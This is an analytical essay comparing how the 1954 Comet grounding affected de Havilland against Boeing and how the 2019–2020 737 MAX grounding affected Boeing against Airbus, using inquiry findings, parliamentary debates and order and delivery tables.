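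The rival's capacity matters just as much. The argument about full order books barely applies to a young market in which no maker has a long queue of orders. In 1931 a Fokker airliner crashed and killed Knute Rockne, a famous American football coach, and the US government banned the type from carrying passengers. According to Mowery, the ban created an urgent need for a replacement, which led Boeing to develop its 247 and Douglas its DC-2 and DC-3. By 1936–41 the DC-3 made up more than 86 per cent of deliveries to the main US domestic airlines. This is probably the best example against the view that halts change little, although Boeing, which moved first to fill the gap, did not keep the market.

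Both sides can accept that a halt diverts sales while it lasts, but they differ over whether the maker recovers afterwards. If its workforce regains its skills and its old customers keep buying, the rival's gain should fade. But if the halt has used up the money for the next aircraft, the worst losses may come years after the grounding ends. Faury said that Boeing would "have a choice to make" once the MAX was back in service, and he expected the next generation of single-aisle jets to be very different.

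The last open question is whether rivals share the damage. A rival keeps the whole benefit of a halt only if everyone blames the halted maker alone. If regulators become stricter with every manufacturer, or passengers become nervous about flying in general, the accident hurts the rival too. In April 2019 Faury reported "more scrutiny coming from all over the place" and worried that American and European regulators might stop accepting each other's judgements.

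## Would the Boeing 707 have overtaken the Comet without the grounding?

De Havilland built only military aircraft during the Second World War. When it returned to civil aviation, it set out to use what it had learned from its jet fighters instead of building another propeller airliner. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), design work on the Comet began in September 1946. Four months later, the British government and the state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) agreed to buy Comets without waiting for a prototype. The first Comet flew in July 1949, and on 2 May 1952 a BOAC Comet left London for Johannesburg on the world's first jet service for paying passengers.

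The Comet cruised at 460 mph, about 100 mph faster than any propeller airliner, and cut the journey from London to Tokyo from 86 hours to 36, according to New Atlas' *The Comet, the 707, and the disaster that shaped the Jet Age*. It had only 36 seats, and a single ticket to Johannesburg cost £175, about 20 weeks' pay at the average British wage by Key.Aero's figures. In 1953 the American magazine *Popular Mechanics* estimated that Britain led in jet airliners by three to five years.

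Foreign airlines also ordered the Comet. Air France and another French airline, UAT, each took three Comet 1s. Air India, Japan Air Lines and Panair do Brasil were among those that ordered the Comet 2, which had more powerful engines and a longer range. Three American airlines, Capital, National and Pan Am, ordered the Comet 3, a larger version meant for the Atlantic. Pan Am's order mattered most, because other airlines tended to follow its head, Juan Trippe. He had concluded earlier than most American airline managers that jets would beat turboprops (propellers driven by jet engines).

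The Comet had several accidents that did not lead to a grounding before the ones that ended its career. One aircraft failed to take off at Rome in October 1952, and another at Karachi in March 1953, where 11 people died. Canadian Pacific then cancelled its order for a second Comet. In May 1953 another Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43.

### A ten-week halt and then a long one

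On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba soon after leaving Rome, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC took its Comets out of service the next day, although the government left their certificate of airworthiness in force. A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, considered six possible causes and thought fire was the most likely. Another was metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, but the committee worried more about fatigue in the wings than in the cabin.

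De Havilland believed it had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. In 1953 it had pressurised a front section of the cabin 18,000 times, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. But a stiff bulkhead closed off the open end of the test section, rather close to the windows, so the stresses there may have differed from those in a complete cabin.

Engineers modified the Comets to guard against every cause they could think of, and flights resumed on 23 March with the real cause still unknown. By then the navy had raised the engines and the middle of the wing from the seabed, but not the front of the cabin. On 8 April, a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped flying its Comets at once, and on 12 April the government announced that it had withdrawn the certificate from all of them.

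BOAC promptly stopped flying the Comet after the Elba crash. A prompt halt might protect a maker's reputation, but this one did de Havilland little good because BOAC resumed flights before anyone had found the fault.

### What failed

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, had to find the fault. Its engineers put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would split, whereas one filled with air would have exploded like a 500 lb bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test, and its cabin split after the equivalent of another 1,830.

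That was more than twice as many flights as the Elba aircraft had made (1,290) and more than three times as many as the Naples one (900). At such high stresses, the engineers expected the lives of supposedly identical structures to vary by at least nine to one. Measurements near the corner of a window suggested a stress of more than 40,000 lb per square inch in normal flight, in a metal that broke at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal, and the stress was highest at the edge.

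The court of inquiry concluded that the Comet lost near Elba first fractured in the roof, near a small panel covering an aerial for the direction finder, a radio navigation aid. The court thought the break had most likely started at a bolt hole by one of the panel's corners, where experts found signs of fatigue. Many accounts instead blame the Comet's crashes on its square passenger windows. UNC Charlotte's case study for engineering students says the wreckage showed cracks starting at the window corners, and the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* also describes fatigue around them. Engineers called the roof panel a window too, which probably helped to create the confusion.

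New Atlas slightly overstates the case when it calls the square-window story a myth. The aircraft in the tank did split at the corner of a cabin window that doubled as an escape hatch, and the court blamed high stress around "the windows and other cut-outs" in general. De Havilland therefore had to use thicker metal in the pressure cabin and redesign all the openings, not just make the passenger windows rounder.

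Airlines cancelled their outstanding orders for the Comet 2, and de Havilland concentrated on the Comet 4, which was developed from the Comet 3 and carried more fuel. BOAC ordered 19 Comet 4s in March 1955 and opened the first transatlantic jet passenger service with them on 4 October 1958. Pan Am's first Boeing 707 service, from New York to Paris, followed 22 days later.

### Boeing started before the grounding

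Boeing's board approved a jet transport prototype in April 1952, a few weeks before the Comet first carried paying passengers and two years before the Comet lost its certificate. Bill Allen, Boeing's president, had taken a delegation to Britain in 1950 and seen the Comet fly. Boeing began building the prototype, known as the Dash 80, in November 1952. It left the factory in May 1954, about a month after the Comet lost its certificate, and first flew on 15 July. Key.Aero says Boeing was impressed by the Comet but decided to wait and watch before committing to jets. That may be true of 1950 and 1951, but the Dash 80 was almost finished when the Comet was grounded.

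The Comet itself probably did more than its grounding to push Boeing to build a jet airliner. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the American aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, describes the American shock at Britain's lead as a milder version of the later reaction to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. It leaves open whether the Comet's performance or Boeing's own experience with jet bombers persuaded the company.

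Boeing also reduced the cost of its $16 million prototype by deducting it from heavily taxed profits. The Korean War had brought heavy orders for bombers and a tax on profits above their 1946–49 level. Boeing had earned little in those years, so its effective tax rate was 82 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Douglas and 48 per cent for Lockheed. If those rates applied to the whole sum, the prototype would have cost Boeing $2.9 million in after-tax profit, compared with $5.1 million for Douglas and $8.3 million for Lockheed. A tax court ruled in 1962 that Boeing had not been entitled to do this, but by then the company could easily afford to pay.

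The US Air Force then paid for much of the rest. It needed a jet tanker to refuel its bombers in flight, and Allen had made sure the new design could serve as either a tanker or an airliner. Lockheed won the design competition, but Boeing, whose aircraft was already flying, received a production order in 1954. Boeing could therefore fix most of its early production problems at government expense. In 1955 Allen persuaded the Air Force to let Boeing build tankers and airliners on the same line, so the airliner could use the tanker's tooling. Despite this help, the airliner did not break even until 1964.

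Douglas, which dominated the market for propeller airliners, began secret studies of a jet in mid-1952 but did not announce the DC-8 until June 1955. On 13 October that year, Pan Am ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 DC-8s. Other airlines rushed to order jets too, because propeller aircraft could not compete with them. By the start of 1958, before either company's jets had carried a paying passenger, Boeing had sold 150 and Douglas 133.

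*The Jet Makers* gives four main reasons for Boeing's success: Allen's financing, Boeing's experience with large jets, an aggressive sales campaign, and its competitors' belief that there would be another generation of propeller airliners. The Comet's grounding is not one of them. But these reasons mainly explain why Boeing beat other American companies, so they don't show how it would have fared against a Comet that had never been grounded.

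### Four aircraft compared

| | Comet 1 | Comet 4 | Boeing 707 | Douglas DC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passenger service | May 1952 | October 1958 | October 1958 | September 1959 |
| Seats | 36 | up to 99 in the stretched 4B | 137 in two classes, 174 in one | 123 in an early version |
| Cruising speed | 460 mph | slower than the 707 | up to 600 mph | similar to the 707 |
| Range | 1,500 miles | New York to London non-stop, but one stop westward | 3,000 miles at first, more in later versions | similar to the 707 |
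| Number built | about 20 | 76 | 1,010, including the smaller 720 | 556 |

De Havilland built 114 Comets, including prototypes and military versions. The 707 total includes 154 Boeing 720s, a shorter version for medium-range routes.

The American jets also cost much less to run per seat. In 1954 Boeing expected a 707 to do the work of three propeller-driven DC-6s at twice the operating cost of one, which would have cut the cost per seat-mile by a third. *The Jet Makers* says that in service the 707 did the work of five. If Boeing was right about the operating cost, the saving was 60 per cent.

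The first Comet cost more to run than a DC-6, but New Atlas says it could make a profit when only 43 per cent full, with 16 passengers. High fares made this possible. But Pan Am introduced cheaper coach fares across the Atlantic in 1952, the year the Comet entered service. Air travel was becoming a mass market, and a small, fast and expensive aircraft was badly suited to it.

### What "without the grounding" means

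If the authorities had let the Comets keep flying, more would have crashed. The aircraft tested in the water tank lasted 3,060 flights, which the engineers thought might correspond to about 2,500 in real service, where vibration and rough landings add to the wear. At the Elba aircraft's rate of roughly 60 flights a month, the tank aircraft would have reached 2,500 flights by early 1956, and weaker ones would have broken up sooner. Those crashes would have hurt de Havilland far more than the grounding did. On this reading, the fault had already made the existing Comets unsellable, so the grounding did not cost Britain the jet market.

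The more useful comparison is with a Comet whose cabin was strong enough from the start, so that it never needed grounding. This comparison counts the effects of both the crashes and the grounding, so it gives the largest plausible estimate of how much the halt harmed de Havilland. It is also presumably what most people have in mind when they say that the Comet's misfortune gave the market to Boeing.

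### The case that the grounding decided it

De Havilland lost its customers just as they were choosing their first jets. Pan Am had ordered Comets before it ordered any American jet, so it was clearly willing to buy a British aircraft. When it ordered from Boeing and Douglas, the Comet had been out of service for 18 months and BOAC's Comet 4s were almost three years from delivery. *The Jet Makers* says the Comet had "almost" won a strong foothold in the American domestic market, but that its lead "had evaporated" by the time the investigators found the fault.

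If Pan Am had flown the Comet 3, it would also have forced other airlines to buy jets, because an airline with much better aircraft could take a large share of its competitors' passengers. For a year or more, the Comet might have been the only suitable jet on offer. Fleet lock-in would then have led some of these airlines to order more Comets.

The grounding also cost de Havilland the chance to learn from its aircraft in daily use. BOAC had by then flown Comets for almost 25,000 hours, and no other company had comparable experience of running jets on a timetable, maintaining them at distant airports and handling passengers' complaints. Boeing could learn much about large jets from its bombers, but not how to run jets in airline service.

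The Comet disasters may also have helped Boeing by encouraging Douglas to delay building a jet. They cooled the airlines' interest in jets and seemed to support Douglas's decision to stay with propellers. Douglas took 200 orders for piston-engined airliners in the first half of 1955, which must have made the delay look sensible. Its founder, Donald Douglas, summed up the fast-second argument when he said that "the race is not always to the swiftest nor the first to start". Waiting had worked for Douglas twice before, when it followed Boeing's airliners with better ones. This time Boeing's lead was too long, and the DC-8 was no better than the 707. So the grounding may have done more to help Boeing beat Douglas than to help an American company beat the Comet.

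### What Boeing and Douglas learned from the inquiry

The inquiry was public, and the court published its findings in 1955, while Boeing and Douglas were still settling their designs. Boeing had built the Dash 80 largely by hand, with little production tooling, and it widened the 707's cabin twice before production to satisfy airlines. Boeing could therefore have strengthened the structure at little extra cost, whereas de Havilland had to redesign an aircraft it had already sold.

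It is less clear how much Boeing needed the lesson, because the two companies' test pilots gave accounts that are hard to reconcile. Boeing's Tex Johnston wrote in his memoirs that its engineers had chosen a much thicker skin months before anyone knew of the Comet's weakness, and had also welded in titanium strips to stop cracks from spreading. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled that people from Boeing and Douglas had told him privately that the same thing would have happened to them if it had not happened to de Havilland first. Both men had reason to favour their own company's version.

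Knowledge of fatigue was also spreading before the Elba crash. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that makers test new cabins by pressurising them 15,000 times to a third above working pressure. De Havilland ran its own tests that summer in response to this new concern. A rival designing a jet in 1954 would probably have paid some attention to cabin fatigue even if no Comet had crashed, though perhaps less than it did after the crashes.

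Boeing made use of the Comet's history. It added flaps to the front of the 707's wing because early Comets had had take-off accidents when pilots raised the nose too far. It also staged a demonstration in which five giant blades struck a 707 fuselage, which leaked air but did not burst. The demonstration was good advertising, but it would have meant little to the public if the Comets had not broken up.

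None of these benefits came from the grounding itself, since Boeing could have learned just as much from a published inquiry into aircraft that were still in service. The grounding gave de Havilland's competitors time to work the lessons into their own jets while de Havilland had none on sale.

### The case that Boeing would have won anyway

BOAC's choices are the best evidence that the Comet would have lost its lead. In 1956 the airline ordered the larger Boeing 707, although it already had 19 Comet 4s on order and faced strong political pressure to buy British. In 1959, a year after the Comet 4 opened the Atlantic service, BOAC began to move its Comets to other routes. If the Comet's most loyal customer wanted a larger aircraft for its most important route, other airlines would surely have wanted one too.

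BOAC replaced the repaired Comet on the Atlantic because the aircraft was too small. It had no known fault by then, and a sound cabin in 1952 would not have solved the size problem. However, BOAC chose the 707 after two years without Comets. If Comet 3s had been in service by then, it might have ordered fewer 707s or ordered them later.

De Havilland could have built a larger jet, but it would have been competing with Boeing, which had a big home market and a military customer willing to pay for a similar aircraft as a tanker. American cities are large and far apart, so American airlines needed many long-range airliners. In Britain, BOAC ordered Comets about a dozen at a time. The British government also supported de Havilland by ordering the Comet before it was built, but it offered nothing on the scale of the American tanker programme.

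Boeing's American competitors could not keep up with it, though none of them had a jet airliner grounded for long. Regulators did not ground the DC-8, and Douglas had a better sales force than Boeing and closer ties to the airlines, yet Boeing outsold it by almost two to one. General Dynamics lost so much money on its own jets, the 880 and 990, that the company nearly failed. Lockheed chose to build a turboprop and sold only 188. This suggests that even without the grounding, de Havilland would have needed a very large head start to keep up with Boeing.

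British makers lost an early lead in turboprops without any grounding like the Comet's. The Vickers Viscount sold well in the United States, and Vickers built 438. The next large British turboprop, the Bristol Britannia, sold only 80 because it arrived as passengers were turning to jets. The comparison with the Comet isn't exact, since Vickers and Bristol were different companies and turboprops were losing ground everywhere, but it does show that an early British success need not have led to a lasting one.

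### The larger jet that Britain cancelled

Britain had a design closer in size to the American jets. Vickers was developing the V-1000, a military transport for the Royal Air Force, and hoped to sell a civil version called the VC7. The VC7 would have had four Rolls-Royce Conway engines and the range to cross the Atlantic. The government had spent about £2.3 million on the V-1000 when it cancelled the project in November 1955, a month after Pan Am ordered American jets.

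Paul Williams, a Conservative member of Parliament, attacked the decision in a debate on 8 December 1955 (Hansard, 1955). He said that the VC7's performance was remarkably similar to that of the 707 and the DC-8, though it was a little slower and weighed less. The Minister of Supply, Reginald Maudling, had objected that the civil aircraft existed only on paper. Williams replied that the DC-8 did too, and that newspapers were reporting more than 200 orders for it. He warned that without the VC7, BOAC would have to buy American aircraft for the Atlantic by the early 1960s. BOAC ordered 707s in 1956.

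The VC7 would have given Britain a competitor of the right size, but it might have arrived at about the same time as the longer-range 707, which entered service in 1959. Another Conservative, Arthur Harvey, said Vickers could be two years ahead of Boeing and Douglas, which was too optimistic even on his own figures. He expected the VC7 to need perhaps another £11 million and to be flying across the Atlantic in 1959 or 1960, while the 707 was in service by October 1958. Vickers also admitted that it was a year behind schedule, and the aircraft's basic weight had grown from about 96,000 lb to 112,000 lb.

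There were reasonable arguments for cancelling it. Ian Orr-Ewing told the House that Britain had long backed too many projects and spread its engineers too thinly, and that Vickers was already busy with the Viscount and its successor. He was less convincing when he said "without fear of contradiction" that the Comet 4 and the Britannia would be cheaper to buy and operate than the American jets, a claim BOAC evidently did not accept, at least for the Atlantic.

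Maudling's main reason was that no British airline wanted the aircraft. *Vickers V.1000*, a history published by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, quotes him as saying that Britain could not launch such an aircraft on the world market without a buyer at home. It also says that BOAC's head, Miles Thomas, doubted that Rolls-Royce could get enough power from the Conway engine. Rolls-Royce did make the engine work, and Boeing and Douglas both later sold jets that used it.

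The Comet's grounding could have affected this decision in two opposite ways. By late 1955 BOAC had committed itself to the Comet 4 and the Britannia, so it had less reason to order a third long-range airliner. If de Havilland had not needed rescuing, some of the money and political support it received might have gone to Vickers. But the grounding also gave BOAC a reason to want an alternative. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons on 20 December that BOAC had shown interest in the VC7 when the Comet's future was in doubt, but had not placed an order even then.

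The second effect is better documented. BOAC did not order the VC7, the one British aircraft that might have matched the 707, even with its only jet out of service. The airline would probably have been no keener to order the VC7 if its Comets had been flying normally.

### How much the halt explains

The Comet was out of normal passenger service for about 54 months, from April 1954 to October 1958. By the lead formula, its lead after the halt should have been L − 54(1 − s) months, where L is its lead before the halt and s is the share of normal progress that de Havilland kept up. *Popular Mechanics* estimated the original lead at three to five years, which makes L between 36 and 60.

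| Share of normal progress kept up | Result if the lead was 36 months | Result if the lead was 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months behind | 6 months ahead |
| One third | level | 24 months ahead |
| One half | 9 months ahead | 33 months ahead |

The Comet 4 entered transatlantic service 22 days before the 707, so the two were about level. If Britain had a three-year lead before the grounding, de Havilland must have made only a third of its normal progress during the halt. That seems low, because it flew the Comet 3 three months after the Comet lost its certificate and had BOAC's order for the Comet 4 within a year. A five-year lead would be even harder to explain, because de Havilland would have had to go backwards during the halt to lose all of it.

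More likely, the lead was smaller than the magazine thought, at least for a jet that could cross the Atlantic. The Comet 3 and the Dash 80 both first flew in July 1954. The first Comet had taken 33 months to get from its first flight to passenger service. At that pace, the Comet 3 would have entered service in April 1957, 18 months before the 707. Because it was developed from an existing aircraft, it might have needed only 24 months, which would have made its lead 27 months. If de Havilland lost a lead of 18 to 27 months during the 54-month halt, it kept up between half and two-thirds of its normal progress, which fits its record better.

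The 54 months also overstate how long the fault kept the Comet on the ground. The Royal Air Force (RAF) began to receive strengthened Comet 2s in 1955, and that November Maudling told Parliament that the RAF's transport force would be flying them, according to Hansard. By then de Havilland knew how to build a safe Comet. Airlines had to wait until 1958 because they no longer wanted the Comet 2 and the Comet 4 was not ready. De Havilland would have needed a larger aircraft to compete with Boeing even without the accidents, so the accidents caused only part of that wait.

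Boeing built 1,010 of the 707 and 720, and de Havilland built 114 Comets. For the two to finish level at 562 each, 448 sales would have had to move from Boeing to de Havilland. To deliver that many extra Comets during the halt, de Havilland would have had to build more than eight a month for four and a half years. Douglas, a much larger maker of airliners, did not plan to reach eight DC-8s a month until 1960. De Havilland was already short of factory space, and it later built Comet 4s at an average of about one a month.

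If de Havilland had instead delivered two extra Comets a month throughout the halt, it would have sold 108 more, almost doubling its total. If each had replaced a 707, the extra sales would have closed about 24 per cent of the gap, and four a month would have closed 48 per cent. Both figures overstate how much of the gap the grounding explains, because airlines would have bought some of those Comets before any 707 was available and then bought 707s as well.

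These estimates leave out the profits from uninterrupted Comet sales. With another hundred sales and a satisfied Pan Am, de Havilland could perhaps have afforded to launch a jet as large as the 707 without waiting for BOAC. But to compete with the 707 in time, it would have had to start by about 1955, before most of those profits came in, and Boeing already had its tanker contract by then. Without the grounding, the Comet would probably have been the only jet airliner on Atlantic routes for a year or two and made de Havilland a much stronger second or third in the market. The grounding accounts for most of the loss of that position, but for only perhaps a quarter of Boeing's margin over de Havilland. The size of the aircraft, American military money and the choices of BOAC and the British government better explain the rest.

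## How much of Airbus's lead came from the 737 MAX grounding?

The Comet estimates depend on guesses about how many jets de Havilland could have built. The evidence on the 737 MAX is much better because Boeing and Airbus publish their orders and deliveries every month. Airbus was already ahead in single-aisle orders before the grounding. Its lead over the MAX has since more than tripled, from about 1,340 aircraft at the end of 2018 to about 4,780 in October 2026. But more than half of that increase came after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again.

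### A hurried answer to the A320neo

In both MAX crashes, faulty sensor data caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*). The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so in January 2021. China's regulator accepted the repairs in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

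The flaw began with Boeing's decision to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which it made because it feared losing customers to the A320neo. This let Boeing certify the MAX as a version of the existing 737, which spared airlines expensive simulator training. But the new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added the MCAS software to compensate. It later gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor.

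Airbus's success was therefore partly a cause of the grounding as well as a result of it. Any estimate of how much the grounding helped Airbus must first subtract the lead Airbus already had.

### The makers' figures

These are the two companies' totals for aircraft of all sizes. Backlogs are as of the end of each year, and the figures for 2026 run to the end of October.

| Year | Boeing net orders | Airbus net orders | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing backlog | Airbus backlog |
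|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 768 | 1,080 | 762 | 635 | 5,795 | 6,787 |
| 2016 | 668 | 731 | 748 | 688 | 5,715 | 6,874 |
| 2017 | 912 | 1,109 | 763 | 718 | 5,864 | 7,260 |
| 2018 | 893 | 747 | 806 | 800 | 5,951 | 7,577 |
| 2019 | −87 | 768 | 380 | 863 | 5,406 | 7,482 |
| 2020 | −1,026 | 268 | 157 | 566 | 4,223 | 7,184 |
| 2021 | 479 | 507 | 340 | 611 | 4,250 | 7,082 |
| 2022 | 774 | 820 | 480 | 661 | 4,578 | 7,239 |
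| 2023 | 1,314 | 2,094 | 528 | 735 | 5,626 | 8,598 |
| 2024 | 317 | 826 | 348 | 766 | 5,595 | 8,658 |
| 2025 | 1,173 | 889 | 600 | 793 | 6,130 | 8,754 |
| 2026 | 783 | 1,305 | 524 | 621 | 6,457 | 9,436 |

Boeing delivered more aircraft than Airbus in every year from 2015 to 2018, though by only six in 2018. Airbus has delivered more every year since. But Boeing won more orders than Airbus in 2018 and again in 2025. Kamel (2026), in *Boeing beat Airbus for jet orders and hit seven-year delivery high*, took the 2025 result as a sign of a gradual turnaround.

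The totals include wide-body aircraft, which the MAX grounding did not affect. The next table covers only the competing single-aisle families. Its order figures are for the A320neo and the MAX, while its delivery figures also include older versions of the A320 and the 737.

| Year | A320neo net orders | MAX net orders | A320neo share of all orders to date | A320 deliveries | 737 deliveries | A320 share of deliveries |
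|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 887 | 410 | 59% | 491 | 495 | 50% |
| 2016 | 561 | 540 | 58% | 545 | 490 | 53% |
| 2017 | 926 | 774 | 57% | 558 | 529 | 51% |
| 2018 | 531 | 662 | 56% | 626 | 580 | 52% |
| 2019 | 652 | −136 | 59% | 642 | 127 | 83% |
| 2020 | 263 | −529 | 62% | 446 | 43 | 91% |
| 2021 | 444 | 375 | 62% | 483 | 263 | 65% |
| 2022 | 770 | 561 | 62% | 516 | 387 | 57% |
| 2023 | 1,689 | 883 | 62% | 571 | 396 | 59% |
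| 2024 | 615 | 242 | 63% | 602 | 265 | 69% |
| 2025 | 560 | 577 | 62% | 607 | 447 | 58% |
| 2026 | 963 | 540 | 62% | 483 | 400 | 55% |

For each family, the yearly order figures add up to within about 1 per cent of the makers' own running totals.

### Why Boeing's totals for 2019 disagree

News reports gave different totals for Boeing's 2019 orders, which the aviation journalist Richard Schuurman reconciles. Boeing took 246 new orders. Cancellations and conversions (changes to existing orders, such as a switch to another model) removed 192, leaving 54. Boeing then subtracted another 141 under the accounting rule on doubtful orders, which produced the widely reported figure of −87.

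The accounting removals are a poor measure of the grounding's effect. Boeing removed 210 aircraft in the first quarter, 200 of them 737s, according to CAPA's *Boeing takes 210 orders off books due to ASC 606* (2019). The quarter ended less than three weeks after the grounding began, so many of those orders were probably already in doubt. The total for the whole year was only 141, so Boeing must have put some of them back by December.

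The same rule explains why there are two backlog figures for the end of 2019. Boeing had contracts for 5,625 aircraft, but FlightGlobal reported 5,406, the number left after the accounting removals. The first table uses the contract figures through 2018 and the figures after removals from 2019 on.

The exact number of MAX orders Boeing lost that year is less certain. GeekWire gives −183 for all versions of the 737. For the MAX alone, Schuurman gives −73, while the series in the second table gives −136. Using Schuurman's figure would reduce Airbus's 2019 gain by 63 aircraft.

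The gap between the two kinds of figure was even wider in 2020. AirInsight reported that the MAX backlog had shrunk by 860 aircraft by the end of July, although customers cancelled only 641 in the whole year. The larger number presumably includes accounting removals. In 2022 and 2023 Boeing's backlog grew by 296 aircraft more than its net orders and deliveries can explain, most likely because it restored orders it had earlier written off, from customers who had not gone to Airbus.

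Even recent order totals can vary. Reuters put Boeing's net orders for 2025 at 1,075 instead of 1,173, according to AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026). Both figures exceed Airbus's 889.

### Airbus's share of orders before and after

Two counts made almost four years apart seem to show that the grounding made no difference to Airbus's share of orders. AirInsight's earlier, undated count found 4,510 orders for the A320neo family and 3,090 for the MAX, which gives Airbus 59.3 per cent. It probably comes from early 2016, because Boeing's yearly figures show 3,073 MAX orders by the end of 2015. In November 2019, eight months into the grounding, Fortune reported 7,058 orders for the A320neo and more than 5,000 for the MAX, which gives Airbus about 58.5 per cent.

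But Boeing had been catching up in between. From 2016 to 2018 the MAX won 1,976 net orders, almost as many as the A320neo's 2,018, and Airbus's share of all orders to date fell to 56 per cent by the end of 2018. That share rose to 59 per cent in 2019 and 62 per cent in 2020, and has hardly moved since. The two counts match only because the share Airbus gained after the grounding happened to offset what it had lost before.

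Three years is a short baseline, since one big contract can change a year's result. Airbus took 54 per cent of net orders over the six years from 2013 to 2018, and has taken 61 per cent since the start of 2021. Its share has therefore risen by about 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

The timing of that rise suggests that the grounding did not cause it. In 2021 and 2022, the first two years after the MAX's return, Airbus took 56 per cent of net orders, the same as its share of all orders up to the end of 2018. If airlines had turned against the MAX for good, the damage would probably have been worst in those years. Airbus's share jumped to 66 per cent only in 2023, when the Indian airline IndiGo, an Airbus customer from the start, ordered 500 A320-family aircraft at once. Without that order, Airbus's share that year would have been 57 per cent.

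Boeing may have had to cut prices to recover, which order counts don't show. The consultant Scott Hamilton told Fortune that discounts on single-aisle aircraft were often as high as 60 per cent of the list price even before the grounding. He guessed that SunExpress, which ordered ten more MAXs in November 2019, got another 5 or 10 per cent off, or perhaps more. At a 60 per cent discount, an airline pays 40 per cent of the list price, so another 10 percentage points off would cut Boeing's revenue from that aircraft by a quarter.

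### Who switched and who stayed

The clearest case of an airline switching from Boeing to Airbus during the grounding was Flyadeal, a Saudi low-cost carrier. *Airbus On Track To Become World’s Top Plane Manufacturer* (Katz, 2019) reports that Flyadeal dropped a tentative commitment to as many as 50 MAXs, and that its parent company ordered 30 A320neos for it. Boeing had never booked the 50 MAXs as a firm order, so they do not appear among its cancellations.

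Few customers with firm orders left Boeing in 2019. Katz reports that airlines switched or cancelled 85 orders for 737s in the first half of the year, and some of those orders may have moved to other Boeing models. In November, Fortune still described the number of swaps and cancellations as "a trickle".

During the grounding, airlines promised Boeing more orders than they are publicly known to have placed. International Airlines Group signed a letter of intent for 200 MAXs in June 2019. By September 2026, Boeing's customer list showed 60 for Vueling, one of the group's airlines, and Boeing had delivered none of them. Air Astana, which had said it would order 30, was not on the list. Either company could be among the customers that Boeing does not name, but the public total is 60 of the 230 aircraft promised.

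Several airlines that had already ordered the A320neo have since bought the MAX as well. Delta ordered 100 in 2022, Lufthansa 60 in 2023 and Pegasus, a Turkish low-cost airline, 100 in 2024. Airlines have also moved the other way. Jet2, a British airline that had mostly flown 737s, first ordered A321neos in August 2021 and has since raised its total to 146. That was a serious loss for Boeing, but it is hard to attribute to the grounding, because the FAA had cleared the MAX nine months earlier and Boeing could have sold it to Jet2.

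Even the two airlines whose aircraft crashed have remained customers. Lion Air still had 229 MAXs on order in September 2026. Ethiopian Airlines had ordered 61 in total and received 21. The leasing company Avolon cancelled 75 MAXs in April 2020, when the aircraft was still grounded and the pandemic had just begun, but ordered 140 in October 2026.

### Airbus built hardly any more aircraft

In 2019 Boeing delivered 453 fewer 737s than the year before. Airbus, which had no free delivery slots, delivered 16 more A320s.

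Airbus delivered 642 A320-family aircraft in 2019 and has not matched that number in any full year since. Its total for all aircraft was 863 in 2019 and 793 in 2025. Airbus (2026) blamed "significant Pratt & Whitney engine shortages" for holding back its production. Airbus was building fewer aircraft than before, so its large lead in deliveries came from Boeing's decline.

Airbus's orders weren't unusually high in 2019. The A320neo won 652 net orders that year, compared with an average of 673 a year from 2016 to 2018. According to The Conversation, IndiGo alone ordered 300 of these aircraft that October. The MAX went from an average of 659 net orders a year to −136. If most of the missing MAX buyers had switched to Airbus immediately, its orders should have risen sharply, so most of them seem to have waited.

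This is the best evidence on the effect of the grounding alone, because the pandemic had not yet begun. It is not conclusive, since Airbus might have had a bad year even without the grounding. Airbus had a very weak first quarter, and some of its later orders may have come from airlines that would otherwise have chosen the MAX. But any such gains were too small to lift Airbus's orders above their normal level.

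### Separating the grounding from the pandemic

Airbus's deliveries give a rough idea of what the pandemic would have done to Boeing without the grounding. In 2018 Boeing delivered 0.93 737s for every A320 that Airbus delivered. If that ratio had held, Boeing's shortfall in any later year would be

shortfall = 0.93 × A320 deliveries − 737 deliveries

For 2020 this gives 0.93 × 446 − 43, or about 370 aircraft. A simple comparison with 2018 gives 537, so the pandemic accounts for roughly 170 of the missing deliveries. For 2019 the formula gives about 470. The method assumes that the grounding did not affect Airbus's own output, which seems reasonable because Airbus was already building as many aircraft as it could.

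The grounding's effect on orders is harder to separate from the pandemic's. In 2020 customers cancelled 641 MAXs and ordered 112. Airlines had a reason to cancel because the pandemic had left them with too many aircraft, and the grounding allowed them to do so without penalty. But many gained that right only once their deliveries were a year late, in March 2020 or later, just as air travel collapsed.

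Neither the grounding nor the pandemic would probably have been enough to cause Boeing's 2020 losses alone. In 2019 the MAX was grounded but people were still flying, and few airlines cancelled. In 2020 Airbus's customers were in just as much trouble as Boeing's, but most had no such right to cancel, and the A320neo family still ended the year with 263 net orders. We cannot tell from these figures how many airlines would have left if the grounding had lasted 20 months in a healthy market. The fairest estimate is a range from none of the 2020 losses being due to the grounding to all of them.

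### The A321neo

Airbus's biggest gains have been in the A321neo, the longest member of the A320neo family, which was already outselling its Boeing rival before the crashes. AirInsight counted 1,108 orders for it in about 2016, against 217 for the MAX 9, its closest competitor at the time. In February 2018 AirInsight judged the MAX 8 "highly competitive" with the standard A320neo but found the MAX 9 and the new, longer MAX 10 weak against the A321neo. Both companies then had backlogs of about seven years.

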